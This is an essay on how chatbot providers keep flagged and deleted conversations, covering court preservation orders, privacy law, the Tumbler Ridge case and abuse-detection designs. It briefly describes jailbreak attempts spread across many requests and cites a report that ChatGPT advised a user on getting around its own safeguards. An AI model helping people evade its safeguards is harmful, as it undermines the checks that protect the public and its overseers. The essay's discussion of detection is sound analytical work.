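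An unsigned draft order from June in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* (2025) would have lifted the preservation order after a result in OpenAI's favor and let the company recover some of its storage costs. OpenAI later searched its 30-day tables as part of court-ordered sampling. The publishers describe what the search found in their 2026 filing, but the findings are blacked out in the public copy, so outsiders can't tell whether the deleted chats were different.

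### What the order covered and what OpenAI still has

The order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It also applied to the API, except for customers whose agreements prevent OpenAI from storing their data. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. In practice, OpenAI preserved the text of prompts and answers.

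OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also preserve new data from accounts associated with almost 90 listed web domains, wherever the users are. The list includes the social network Parler and news sites such as the Deccan Herald.

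| Data | May 13 to September 26, 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or temporary chats, most countries | OpenAI had to keep them | Saved copies remain; new chats follow the ordinary rules |
| The same chats from the EEA, Switzerland or the UK | OpenAI had to keep them | The duty to keep saved copies ended |
| Enterprise, Edu and API data under no-storage agreements | Exempt | Exempt |
| Accounts associated with listed domains | OpenAI had to keep data within the order's scope | OpenAI must also preserve new data |

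OpenAI therefore probably still has a chat that an American deleted in July 2025. It may no longer have a chat that someone in France deleted that month, because the agreement ended the company's duty to keep it. But the agreement didn't set a deadline for deleting it. The order doesn't cover the novelist's chat from March 2026 unless her account is associated with one of the listed domains.

OpenAI describes the remaining data as dating from April to September 2025, although the order began only in May. The 30-day delay in removing deleted chats probably explains the April date. A chat that a user deleted in mid-April could still have been in storage on May 13, when the order stopped OpenAI from removing it.

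OpenAI stores the preserved data separately. It promises that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the data, and only to meet legal obligations. In October 2025, the company added that it would not give the data to The New York Times or the court "at this time". The agreement sets no deadline for OpenAI to delete the data.

The preserved data is separate from the 20 million chats that OpenAI had to give the publishers. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, those chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded temporary chats and any that users had already deleted. OpenAI had to anonymize them first. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Stein upheld the order to hand over the chats.

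The publishers also dispute whether OpenAI fully complied with the preservation order. In July 2026, they asked the court to sanction OpenAI, claiming that it had continued to delete logs and, as a result, had to replace more than a million chats in the sample of 20 million. *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* (Crane-Newman) reports that OpenAI called the allegations false. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the company formally opposed the request in August and denied violating the order.

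The publishers allege that, after the lawsuit began, OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer chats because users had deleted them or turned off chat storage. If that is true, it is mildly reassuring for users, because it means OpenAI did carry out ordinary deletions on a very large scale. It doesn't show what happened to flagged chats.

### Why a court order is different from a safety exception

The order applied to chats because they were about to be deleted, regardless of what they contained. Under its own safety exception, OpenAI decides which deleted chats to keep and can consider their content.

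OpenAI also had to argue about the order in public. Users could read the judge's reasons, the company could appeal, and the general duty to preserve chats ended on a known date. When OpenAI keeps a single chat under the safety exception, the user may never find out, and nobody outside the company has to approve it. OpenAI can also use that chat to investigate abuse or enforce its rules, whereas it promised to use the data it kept for the court only to meet legal obligations.

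The order was a particular problem for European users because it explicitly covered data that privacy laws required OpenAI to delete. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations refers to EU or national law, so an American court order wouldn't qualify on its own. OpenAI would have had a better argument under the exception for legal claims, since it was defending itself in a lawsuit. When it answered users' questions about the GDPR, it said only that it was complying because it had to follow the law, without naming an exception.

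The two kinds of retention can overlap. If a user deleted a chat in July 2025 that OpenAI had already flagged, OpenAI could have kept one copy for the court and another for safety. For a user in France, the October agreement ended the duty to keep the court copy but did not affect the safety copy.

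## Which reasons justify keeping flagged chats, and for how long

Providers keep flagged chats for several reasons, from catching attackers to answering police requests. Each reason requires different data, kept for a different length of time, so a single period such as Anthropic's two years will be too long for some purposes and possibly too short for others.

The storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's GDPR lets a company keep data that identifies people for no longer than its purposes require. The article doesn't specify a number of days, so the company sets the period itself, but it must be able to show that the period fits the purpose. "We might need it one day" is too vague to justify a particular period.

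A company that relies on its legitimate interests must also pass a three-step balancing test: it must have a genuine interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the user's interests and rights must not outweigh it. The first step is easy here, because the GDPR names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. The other two get harder as a chat ages, because an old chat is usually less useful to the company than a new one but would embarrass its author just as much if it leaked.

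A purpose also justifies keeping only the data needed for it. Suppose a provider needs the novelist's chat and account ID for six months to handle appeals, and needs only the chat's text for two years to improve a classifier. It can keep the text for two years but should remove the account ID after six months.

Under Canadian law, keeping data too briefly can also be a fault. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026 IR 01* (2026), from an investigation of OpenAI by four Canadian regulators, cites a federal principle that a company's retention guidelines should include minimum as well as maximum periods.

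### Misuse spread over many requests

Anthropic published its clearest argument for storing chats with its 30-day retention rule for business traffic to Mythos-class models, in force since June 9, 2026. It argues that Claude Mythos 5 is substantially more capable than earlier models, including in ways that could help attackers. It wants to catch repeated jailbreaking attempts, as well as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which classifiers may recognize only across many requests. For example, an attacker might ask for a network scan on Monday, help with a password file on Wednesday and a polite business email on Friday, and each request could also come from an ordinary IT department.

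How long a provider needs to keep related requests depends on how quickly they arrive. Suppose a classifier needs ten of them to recognize an attack. If the attacker sends all ten in one afternoon, a day of storage is enough. If he sends one a week, the tenth arrives 63 days after the first, and a provider that deletes everything after 30 days never has more than five at once. A 30-day limit therefore lets the provider catch fast attacks but not slow ones, although forcing an attacker to work that slowly also has some value.

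Campaigns can run much longer than 30 days. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a Chinese group that used Claude against Vietnamese targets for about nine months, and an extortionist who hit at least 17 organizations in roughly one month. Anthropic disclosed another espionage campaign in November 2025, after noticing suspicious activity in mid-September and spending about ten days mapping the operation. These figures don't show how old the earliest useful chat was. OpenAI's threat reports are even less help because they focus on what the accounts did and seldom give both a start date and a detection date. Still, an investigator who discovers a nine-month campaign in its last month would want the earlier chats, at least to find the other victims.

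Anthropic's argument for keeping all traffic for 30 days doesn't justify keeping flagged traffic for two years. The requests in a slow attack look harmless one by one, so no classifier flags them, and Anthropic deletes them after 30 days however long it keeps flagged chats. Old flagged chats are useful when an attacker reuses a method that once set off a classifier, because investigators can compare the two attempts. But Anthropic doesn't give this reason on its page about the 30-day rule, where it mentions flagged data only as an exception to deletion.

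The balancing test also depends on who can see the stored text. Under the 30-day rule, only a small group of approved reviewers can open the conversations, for reasons such as an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. These limits make it easier to justify keeping harmless business traffic for 30 days.

OpenAI is testing a system that might make even the 30 days unnecessary. The system, called Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related requests from API customers for whom OpenAI stores no prompts or answers, according to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. OpenAI receives a limited signal about the type of misuse, and its staff can't read the text. The customer can investigate the alert in its own records and share those records with OpenAI to appeal.

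If this system finds such patterns as well as storing the text does, a provider could no longer claim that it needs the text to find them. Whether it does is not yet known, because OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers when the newspaper described it. The system must also hold some trace of earlier requests for a while to compare new ones with them. It works best where the customer keeps good records and wants to know about misuse, as a company may well do, so it is less useful when the customer is a consumer planning a fraud.

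### People who come back after a ban

A ban achieves little if the person can simply open a new account, so the provider has to keep some information about the people it has banned. There is no obvious date when it can safely delete that information, because some people return after a long time. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that it had disrupted a Russian influence operation known as Stop News, and a year later it reported on the same operation again.

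However, OpenAI's rule on phone numbers suggests that providers rarely need someone's chats to recognize them. A payment card or device identifier also links a new account to an old one more reliably than the text of a flagged chat does, and it reveals less about the person. The text is more useful against organized campaigns, which may send the same instructions from a new account.

Preventing ban evasion can justify keeping chats only from people the provider has banned or otherwise penalized. If a reviewer dismissed the flag on a novelist's scene, the novelist has no ban to evade, so the provider can't keep her text for this reason.

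A provider may also want to count minor violations that don't deserve a ban on their own. It needs the date, the category and the outcome of any review to do this, but not the conversation. This is probably the best argument for Anthropic's decision to keep scores longer than text. Seven years is still hard to defend for a minor violation, which is very weak evidence of how the same person will behave that much later.

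How long a provider keeps flagged chats should also depend on what the person did. It seems reasonable to keep them for several years if the person planned an attack, and for a few months if the person sent spam.

### Appeals

A provider needs the text itself to decide an appeal, and users are more likely to want their chats kept for appeals than for any other reason.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain for at least six months after a decision such as suspending an account. It isn't settled how far the act applies to chatbots, but a provider could sensibly use six months as a benchmark for keeping flagged chats, and keep them longer if an appeal is still open.

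British Columbia's privacy law sets a longer minimum. If an organization uses someone's personal information to make a decision that directly affects them, it must keep the information for at least a year so that the person can request it. Banning a user because of what she typed looks like such a decision. In their joint report, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its three partners similarly say that generative AI developers should keep information long enough for people to use their right of access, particularly after a decision about them.

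Appeals can justify storing a chat for six months to a year if it led to a penalty, but most flags probably lead to no decision. If a classifier flags the novelist's poisoning scene and nobody takes any action, the novelist has nothing to appeal.

### Police requests and mandatory reports

Under American law, police can ask a communications provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, and can renew the request for another 90. The provider's duty to preserve records begins when the request arrives and covers only the records requested, so it doesn't require the provider to have kept anything beforehand.

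Providers can also contact the police themselves. Under its Europe policy, OpenAI can share a user's data with the authorities without a legal demand, for example if it determines in its "sole discretion" that the user has broken its terms. A provider that does this has a good reason to keep the chat until the police have had time to respond.

US law requires a provider that reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for these reports, to preserve the contents of the report for one year. The REPORT Act of 2024 raised this period from 90 days and allows providers to keep the contents longer for the purpose of reducing online child exploitation.

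The year starts when the provider makes the report, so it can end after the provider's own limit. If Anthropic reported a chat 18 months after it took place, it would have to keep the reported contents until 30 months after the chat, six months past its normal two-year limit. But the duty covers only what the provider reports, so it doesn't justify keeping the poisoning scene or any other flagged chat unrelated to child abuse.

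In other cases, a provider would be keeping chats because the police *might* ask for them. This is a much weaker reason, since it applies to every chat that anyone could ever connect to a crime. Its strength depends on how often old records turn out to matter.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then examined it (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers considered whether to refer it to the police, but did not identify "credible and imminent planning".

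| Date | Event | Time since the ban |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the first account | None |
| February 10, 2026 | The shooting | 7 to 8 months |
| By February 26, 2026 | OpenAI has told police about a second account | About 8 months |
| December 3, 2026 | A judge orders the release of the chat logs | About 17 months |

At first, this seems a strong argument for long retention. If the only copy had been one that OpenAI kept for safety, OpenAI would have deleted the text before the shooting under a six-month limit counted from the ban, but would still have had it under a one-year limit.

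Yet storing the chats didn't prevent anything. The reviewers had everything they needed to make a referral in June 2025 but decided against it. The failure was in their judgment or the criteria they applied, and keeping the chats longer would not have changed either.

Old chats could have helped if someone had reread them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had refined its referral criteria with outside experts "several months ago", and that under the revised protocol OpenAI would report the June account if it were discovered now. If OpenAI had applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence, it might have found the June account in time, depending on when the criteria changed. O'Leary doesn't mention any such check in the letter. A provider that wants to justify long retention by the harm it prevents should be able to say how often it rechecks old cases.

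The case also casts doubt on keeping flagged chats to catch ban evasion. OpenAI had a system for recognizing people who open new accounts after a ban, but it discovered Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public. The ban was less than a year old, so the data from the first account was almost certainly recent enough to use. Either it was the wrong kind of data or the system used it poorly.

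CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) information on the account after the shooting. It isn't known how much this helped. According to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, investigators were also going through electronic devices, social media and other online activity.

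OpenAI still had chat logs in December 2026, but it is unclear why. It normally stores a chat until the user deletes it, and no news report indicates that Van Rootselaar deleted hers. Its safety exception would have allowed it to keep banned content. Until September 26, 2025, the preservation order in the New York Times case would also have stopped it from removing most Canadians' deleted chats. From February 2026, it had a police investigation and then lawsuits to consider. The evidence might have survived even without a safety exception.

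Tumbler Ridge is also an extreme case, which people know about because it ended in a massacre. Anthropic alone bans millions of accounts a year, and nearly all of those bans are not followed by a massacre. The case supports keeping chats for about a year when a reviewer has confirmed a serious concern about violence, but it is a poor basis for deciding how long to keep everything a classifier flags.

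### How old records are when police ask for them

Telecommunications records give a better idea of the typical case. A 2006 EU directive made phone and internet companies store data on who contacted whom, when and from where. Each country chose a period between six months and two years. When the European Commission evaluated the directive in 2011, figures from member states suggested that about 70 percent of the records were no more than three months old when authorities first asked for them, and about 90 percent were no more than six months old.

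The benefit of storing data fell steeply as the data aged. Each of the first six months accounted for 15 percent of requests on average, and each of the following 18 months for about 0.6 percent. A company that moved from six months to two years therefore stored four times as much data to serve the roughly one-tenth of requests that were for older data.

These numbers probably understate the demand for old records, because the police could hardly request two-year-old data in a country where companies deleted it after six months. The count also gives equal weight to requests about stolen phones and murders, while the Commission noted that investigations of terrorism, organized crime and other serious offenses tended to rely on older data. The chats from Van Rootselaar's first account would have been among the oldest 10 percent of requested data at the time of the shooting.

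The comparison with chatbots has further limits. Phone companies stored records about everyone but not what people said, while a chatbot provider stores the content of flagged chats from a much smaller group. A flagged chat is more likely than a random phone record to matter to an investigation, which is a reason to keep it longer, but it also reveals far more about its author, which favors deleting it sooner. Police usually request phone records after a crime, whereas a classifier may flag a chat when no crime ever follows.

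In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive in *Digital Rights Ireland*, partly because it made companies store data about people with no link to any crime. That objection is weaker for flagged chats, since there is at least some suspicion. The court also objected that the directive allowed retention for up to two years without requiring objective criteria for choosing the period or distinguishing types of data by their usefulness. A rule that keeps every flagged chat for the same period, whether it was flagged by mistake or contains a confirmed bomb threat, has much the same weakness.

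### Improving classifiers

Flagged chats are useful for training classifiers because real abuse is rare in ordinary traffic. After Tumbler Ridge, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence. To do this well, OpenAI needs chats from both sides of a threshold and some idea of what happened afterwards. In Van Rootselaar's case, the outcome took more than seven months to emerge, so a company that deletes everything after 30 days can't learn from such outcomes.

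However, the company doesn't need to know who wrote the chats. Once it has recorded the outcome, it can remove the link to the account and keep the text with a label such as "fiction" or "real threat". The text may still identify its author, so removing the link is only a first step.

Mistakenly flagged chats are among the most useful examples for training a classifier, because they show what it should let through. A crime novelist's scene that a reviewer has cleared may be more useful than another obvious threat. Improving classifiers can therefore justify keeping chats that a provider has no other reason to keep. The best solution is to limit how many it keeps. A provider may need a few thousand examples of harmless crime fiction, but it doesn't need every chapter it has ever flagged, and it could ask writers for permission.

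It is harder to say how long the examples stay useful. Attackers change their methods, so old examples gradually become less useful for training. But a fixed test set can remain useful for years, because a company can use it to test whether a new classifier does better than the last one on the same chats.

The Canadian regulators considered a similar argument about the data OpenAI uses to train its language models. OpenAI told them that it keeps the user conversations it trains on for up to three years, after filtering out personal identifiers and separating the chats from accounts. It had no retention schedule for text collected from public websites. It said it needed the raw data to repeat training runs, audit what went into its models and refine its filters.

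The federal commissioner accepted that OpenAI could keep old datasets in a locked archive if it had collected the data lawfully, used the archive only to verify past research, continued to respect people's privacy rights and regularly checked whether it still needed each dataset. Quebec's regulator was stricter. It found that OpenAI hadn't told users specifically enough about these purposes, and recommended that it anonymize the data once the original purpose was over.

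Keeping a set of flagged chats to test classifiers could probably meet the federal conditions. Quebec's objection would be harder to overcome, because Anthropic and OpenAI give users only general descriptions of how they use safety data. A company that wants to keep the novelist's scene as a test case for years should at least tell users that it keeps chats for testing.

### Lawsuits

Survivors and witnesses of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting are suing OpenAI for negligence, as is the government of British Columbia. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. A court could hardly assess those responses without the chat logs.

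Keeping flagged chats for lawsuits can help people other than the provider, because deleting them very quickly would also destroy evidence against it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI wanted to keep the shooter's ChatGPT logs secret and the province opposed sealing them. The judge ordered their release with narrow redactions, for instance of advice on making explosives. The logs bear on OpenAI's conduct as well as the shooter's. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised her on how to get around its own safeguards.

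One of OpenAI's arguments for secrecy was that the Stored Communications Act prohibits disclosure of users' communications. The judge found that OpenAI had failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT. The same act authorizes the 90-day preservation requests, so if it doesn't cover chatbots, the police may need another legal tool to stop a provider from deleting a chat.

People generally have two years to sue over a personal injury in both California and British Columbia, though the deadline can be extended in some cases, such as for children. Anthropic's limit for flagged text is also two years, but Anthropic has never given the deadline for lawsuits as a reason. A case can then take years. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked the American court to send the lawsuits to Canada, partly because much of the evidence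 about what caused the shooting is there.

If possible use in court were reason enough to keep a chat, a provider could keep all of them. Lawyers deal with this through a legal hold, which requires a company to stop deleting relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but lets it keep deleting the rest. After the shooting, OpenAI could expect lawsuits, so it had to keep Van Rootselaar's chats regardless of its usual retention periods.

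A legal hold can't recover a chat that the company has already deleted, so the company has some reason to keep chats from serious incidents until any harm is likely to have come to light. That could mean a year or two for a threat that a reviewer took seriously. A lawsuit over a scene that a reviewer recognized as fiction is so unlikely that it gives the company almost no reason to keep the chat.

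### What regulators have ruled

No privacy regulator appears to have ruled on how long a provider may keep flagged chats. The Canadian investigation of OpenAI, which began in 2023, came closest. It focused on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The regulators found that OpenAI had released them without a finished retention policy for personal information. They recorded OpenAI's explanation that its 30-day deletion rule had "a few limited exceptions" for fraud, legal and similar purposes, but didn't assess those exceptions.

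According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the federal office considered the complaint justified but conditionally resolved, because OpenAI had made or promised changes. But Quebec's regulator considered the retention problem unresolved. OpenAI generally disagreed with the findings.

During the investigation, OpenAI adopted a "Customer Data Retention Schedule" with defined periods for specific categories of users' personal information. The joint report doesn't reproduce the schedule. OpenAI may therefore have an internal limit for flagged chats, even though its consumer policies give none. If it does, the argument that such cases vary too much for any fixed period is much weaker, and the company could publish the figure.

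OpenAI also told the regulators that it tells users on request how long it keeps their information, as Quebec's law requires. A ChatGPT user in Quebec could therefore ask how long OpenAI keeps a chat its systems have flagged. A vague answer would give the user grounds to complain to a regulator that already considers OpenAI's retention practices unlawful.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is conducting a separate investigation. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the commissioner's office asked OpenAI in February for its policies and practices and for details of Van Rootselaar's interactions with ChatGPT. The office opened the investigation in June, after OpenAI failed to comply, and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the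 order. The *Newsroom* of the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia announced the challenge on October 27.

The commissioner is mainly examining how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers and whether those answers could influence behavior. The documents might also show how long OpenAI kept the chats and under which rule, but the office hasn't said it will decide either question.

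## What long retention costs, and how it can be reduced

Real abuse is rare, so even a fairly accurate classifier can flag more harmless chats than violations. A provider that keeps everything its classifiers flag may therefore be storing mostly chats from people who, like the novelist, did nothing wrong.

### How many flags are mistakes

Providers don't publish enough to show how many of their flags are wrong, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a provider handles 10 million chats a day and 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000, break its rules. Its classifiers correctly flag 90 percent of those, or 9,000. They also wrongly flag 0.5 percent of the other 9,990,000 chats, or 49,950. Only about 15 percent of the day's 58,950 flags are correct.

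If the provider keeps every flagged chat for 30 days, it stores about 1.8 million at any time. If it keeps them for two years, it stores about 43 million, and more than 36 million of those are harmless.

The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless chats that the classifiers wrongly flag. Anthropic has published two figures that suggest what is achievable. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons and similar dangers. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on real traffic for a later version. The table shows the example recalculated with each figure, with the other inputs unchanged.

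| False-positive rate | Mistaken flags a day | Share of flags that are right | Flagged chats stored under a two-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (invented) | 49,950 | 15% | 43.0 million |
| 0.38% | 37,962 | 19% | 34.3 million |
| 0.05% | 4,995 | 64% | 10.2 million |

A real provider probably flags a larger share of harmless chats than the last row shows. Both of Anthropic's figures measure refusals, and a company may well flag a chat for review at a lower score than it needs to block an answer. The figures also cover only one narrow kind of danger. A provider that enforces rules on violence, fraud, harassment and self-harm needs several classifiers, and their mistakes add up. If ten classifiers each wrongly flagged a different 0.05 percent of harmless chats, together they would flag 0.5 percent, the rate in the first row.

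### What gets worse with time

The longer a provider keeps a chat, the more chances a thief has to steal it. If a provider had a 1 percent chance each year of having its safety archive stolen (again an invented figure), the risk would be about 0.08 percent for a chat stored for 30 days and about 2 percent for one stored for two years. An archive of flagged chats would also be unusually useful to a blackmailer, because the classifiers have already picked out the sensitive conversations and labeled them by subject.

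There is no well-known case of anyone stealing an archive of flagged conversations, but similar data has leaked. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open, with over a million log entries that included chat histories. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that an attack on a contractor may have exposed ID photos from about 70,000 users. Many had sent them in to appeal decisions about their age, so these photos, like flagged conversations, were held to enforce a company's rules.

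Courts can order chatbot providers to hand over conversations they have kept. In the New York Times case, a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, some of them more than three years old at the time. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that the earlier preservation order in the case didn't affect customers whose data OpenAI had never stored.

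Long retention also gives a company time to find new uses for the data. Twitter collected phone numbers and email addresses to secure people's accounts, then also used them to target advertising. In 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million to settle the US government's case. No chatbot provider is known to have done anything like this with flagged chats. A smaller change is easier to imagine, such as using old safety records to train a product that didn't exist when the user wrote the chat.

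Scores from an old classifier can stay on record after a better one replaces it. If the provider in the example replaced its 0.5 percent classifiers with the 0.05 percent ones, about nine in ten of the harmless chats it used to flag would now pass, but their old scores would remain. If it kept scores for seven years, as Anthropic may, it could have built up about 128 million scores for wrongly flagged chats before the switch.

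OpenAI keeps this kind of record for a much shorter time in its developer business. Its developer documentation lists "classifier outputs" among the data in its abuse monitoring logs, which OpenAI keeps for up to 30 days by default. By November 2026 the documentation also allowed longer retention to protect OpenAI's services or a third party from harm, an exception that wasn't in July's API clause. There seems to be no published evidence that an outdated score has harmed a chatbot user, but users could hardly provide any, since they don't normally see their scores.

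Finally, long retention can deter people from asking some questions. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about government surveillance. The study concerns surveillance by governments, and it can't show whether a two-year retention limit deters people more than a 30-day one. Most chatbot users probably don't know the limits well enough to react to them.

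*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". If 30-day retention can deter companies that have lawyers and contracts, two-year retention could plausibly deter people from asking about suicide or abortion, though nobody appears to have measured this.

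### Deleting the mistakes first

The simplest improvement is to delete a chat soon after a reviewer clears it. A provider can also keep chats with serious violations longer than those with minor ones. The next table applies both ideas to the example with 58,950 flags a day, assuming that people review every flag on the day it appears.

| Reviewer's finding | Chats a day | Kept for | In storage |
|---|---|---|---|
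| Harmless | 49,950 | 30 days | 1.50 million |
| Minor violation | 8,900 | 1 year | 3.25 million |
| Serious violation | 100 | 5 years | 0.18 million |
| All flagged chats | 58,950 | | 4.93 million |

The provider now stores about a ninth of what it would under a flat two-year rule, even though it keeps the most serious cases two and a half times as long. Keeping a bomb threat for a long time barely affects other users. The archive grows large when the provider also keeps chats like the novelist's for a long time.

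Reviewing every flag would be expensive. At three minutes a chat, 58,950 flags a day would take about 2,950 hours, or nearly 370 eight-hour shifts. Strangers would also read almost 50,000 harmless conversations every day, which many users would mind more than an unopened copy on a server. It would be cheaper to let each flag lapse after 90 days unless someone has confirmed it. Under that rule, a provider with no human review would have about 5.3 million flagged chats in storage. It would lose some evidence of slow attacks and some serious threats that nobody had read.

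Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly cleared 2 percent of the serious cases, the provider would delete the text of two serious chats a day, each after 30 days. Waiting 30 days is still safer than deleting a cleared chat at once, because it leaves some time to notice a connection with another chat. Another weakness of graded periods is that somebody has to judge how serious each chat is. If a classifier does this alone, its mistakes will affect whose chats are kept for five years.

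### Keeping less of each chat

A provider can delete the text of a flagged conversation and keep only the classifier's score. This makes a leak less damaging, but the score can still be sensitive, and nobody can check it once the text is gone. The provider should at least store the reviewer's decision and the classifier version with the score. If nobody reviewed the flag, there is a good case for deleting the score together with the text.

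Removing the account link suits chats that a provider keeps only as examples, but the provider can then no longer act against the account, deletion requests become harder to grant, and the text may still contain identifying details. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small downloadable model that finds and masks personal details in text. A tool like this could remove the novelist's name from her title page, but it would be much less useful for disguising a plot that her editor would recognize.

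Encryption protects stored chats against someone who steals a disk or copies a database without the key. If the provider holds the key, it can still read the text, reuse it or hand it to a court. Customer-held keys give stronger protection. Anthropic offers them to eligible organizations under its 30-day rule, along with logs that show customers when someone has accessed their data. However, an investigation may stall if the customer refuses to unlock the data or loses the key.

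A log deters snooping only if someone checks it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting users check it themselves. Its system, CORDE, runs the chatbot in a sealed hardware environment that the provider can't look into. Before any of a user's data leaves, the system records exactly what is leaving, who will receive it and why. The record goes into a second sealed environment that the user can inspect. If the system can't make the record, the data stays inside.

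In their test on a benchmark for AI agents, the extra step made tasks take only 0.44 percent longer, so speed isn't a major objection. But CORDE only makes disclosures visible and doesn't ensure that they are justified. Someone has to read the log afterwards, and the design doesn't control what recipients do with the data. If a chatbot provider used such a log for safety reviews, the novelist could see that someone had opened her chapter, but a person planning an attack could also see that their conversation had been opened. A provider could delay the entry during an investigation, though users would then have to trust it not to delay every entry.

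### How Private Safety Processing works

Private Safety Processing is OpenAI's system for finding misuse across requests without letting its staff read them. It is for approved API customers and is meant to preserve zero data retention, the arrangement under which OpenAI keeps none of a customer's prompts or answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the process roughly as follows.

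1. The customer's software sends a request, and OpenAI's existing automated checks look at that request on its own.
2. The prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and that OpenAI's staff have no copy of.
3. Automated systems examine related requests together. They look for patterns such as repeated attempts to get past a safeguard, coordination between accounts, or an AI agent that keeps going after someone has told it to stop.
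4. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can look into the alert in its own records, and can choose to share some of them with OpenAI to appeal or to support an investigation.

The one exception is images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps so that people can review and report them.

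The text is hidden from OpenAI's employees, but software still has to read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it". Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the design entirely feasible and thinks the hard part is verifying it. In his view, the customer now has the burden of keeping the evidence. OpenAI also learns something from even a brief signal. Shiina and colleagues note that limited outputs still carry information about the user and may reveal more than anyone intended.

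OpenAI previewed the system on August 19, 2026, and began rolling it out in September. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), only a small group of companies had it in late November, and OpenAI had set no date for a wider launch. OpenAI's developer documentation now cites the technical white paper on the system that OpenAI had promised for September.

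The same documentation shows that zero retention has limits. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it for particular models and customers after notifying them in writing, and can then use one of two other arrangements:

- Private Retention, in which OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs of its own and keeps people from reading it unless the law requires that
- Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and under which it may store flagged content and have people review it

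A customer that chose OpenAI to avoid human review could therefore still face it, but only after a warning and only for the models OpenAI names.

OpenAI also announced a small trial of Private Inference on November 25, which isolates a customer's data while the model is working on it. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which was in beta by the end of November. It keeps the 30-day requirement, but the data sits in the customer's cloud account under the customer's own keys. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), alerts go straight to the customer, and Anthropic's employees don't need to look at anything.

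### Why it doesn't carry over to consumer chats

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and neither did zero data retention. Extending it to them would take more than new software, because the design relies on a business between OpenAI and the person who typed the prompt. A private subscriber planning a fraud would receive the alert about himself and could delete the evidence or refuse to unlock it.

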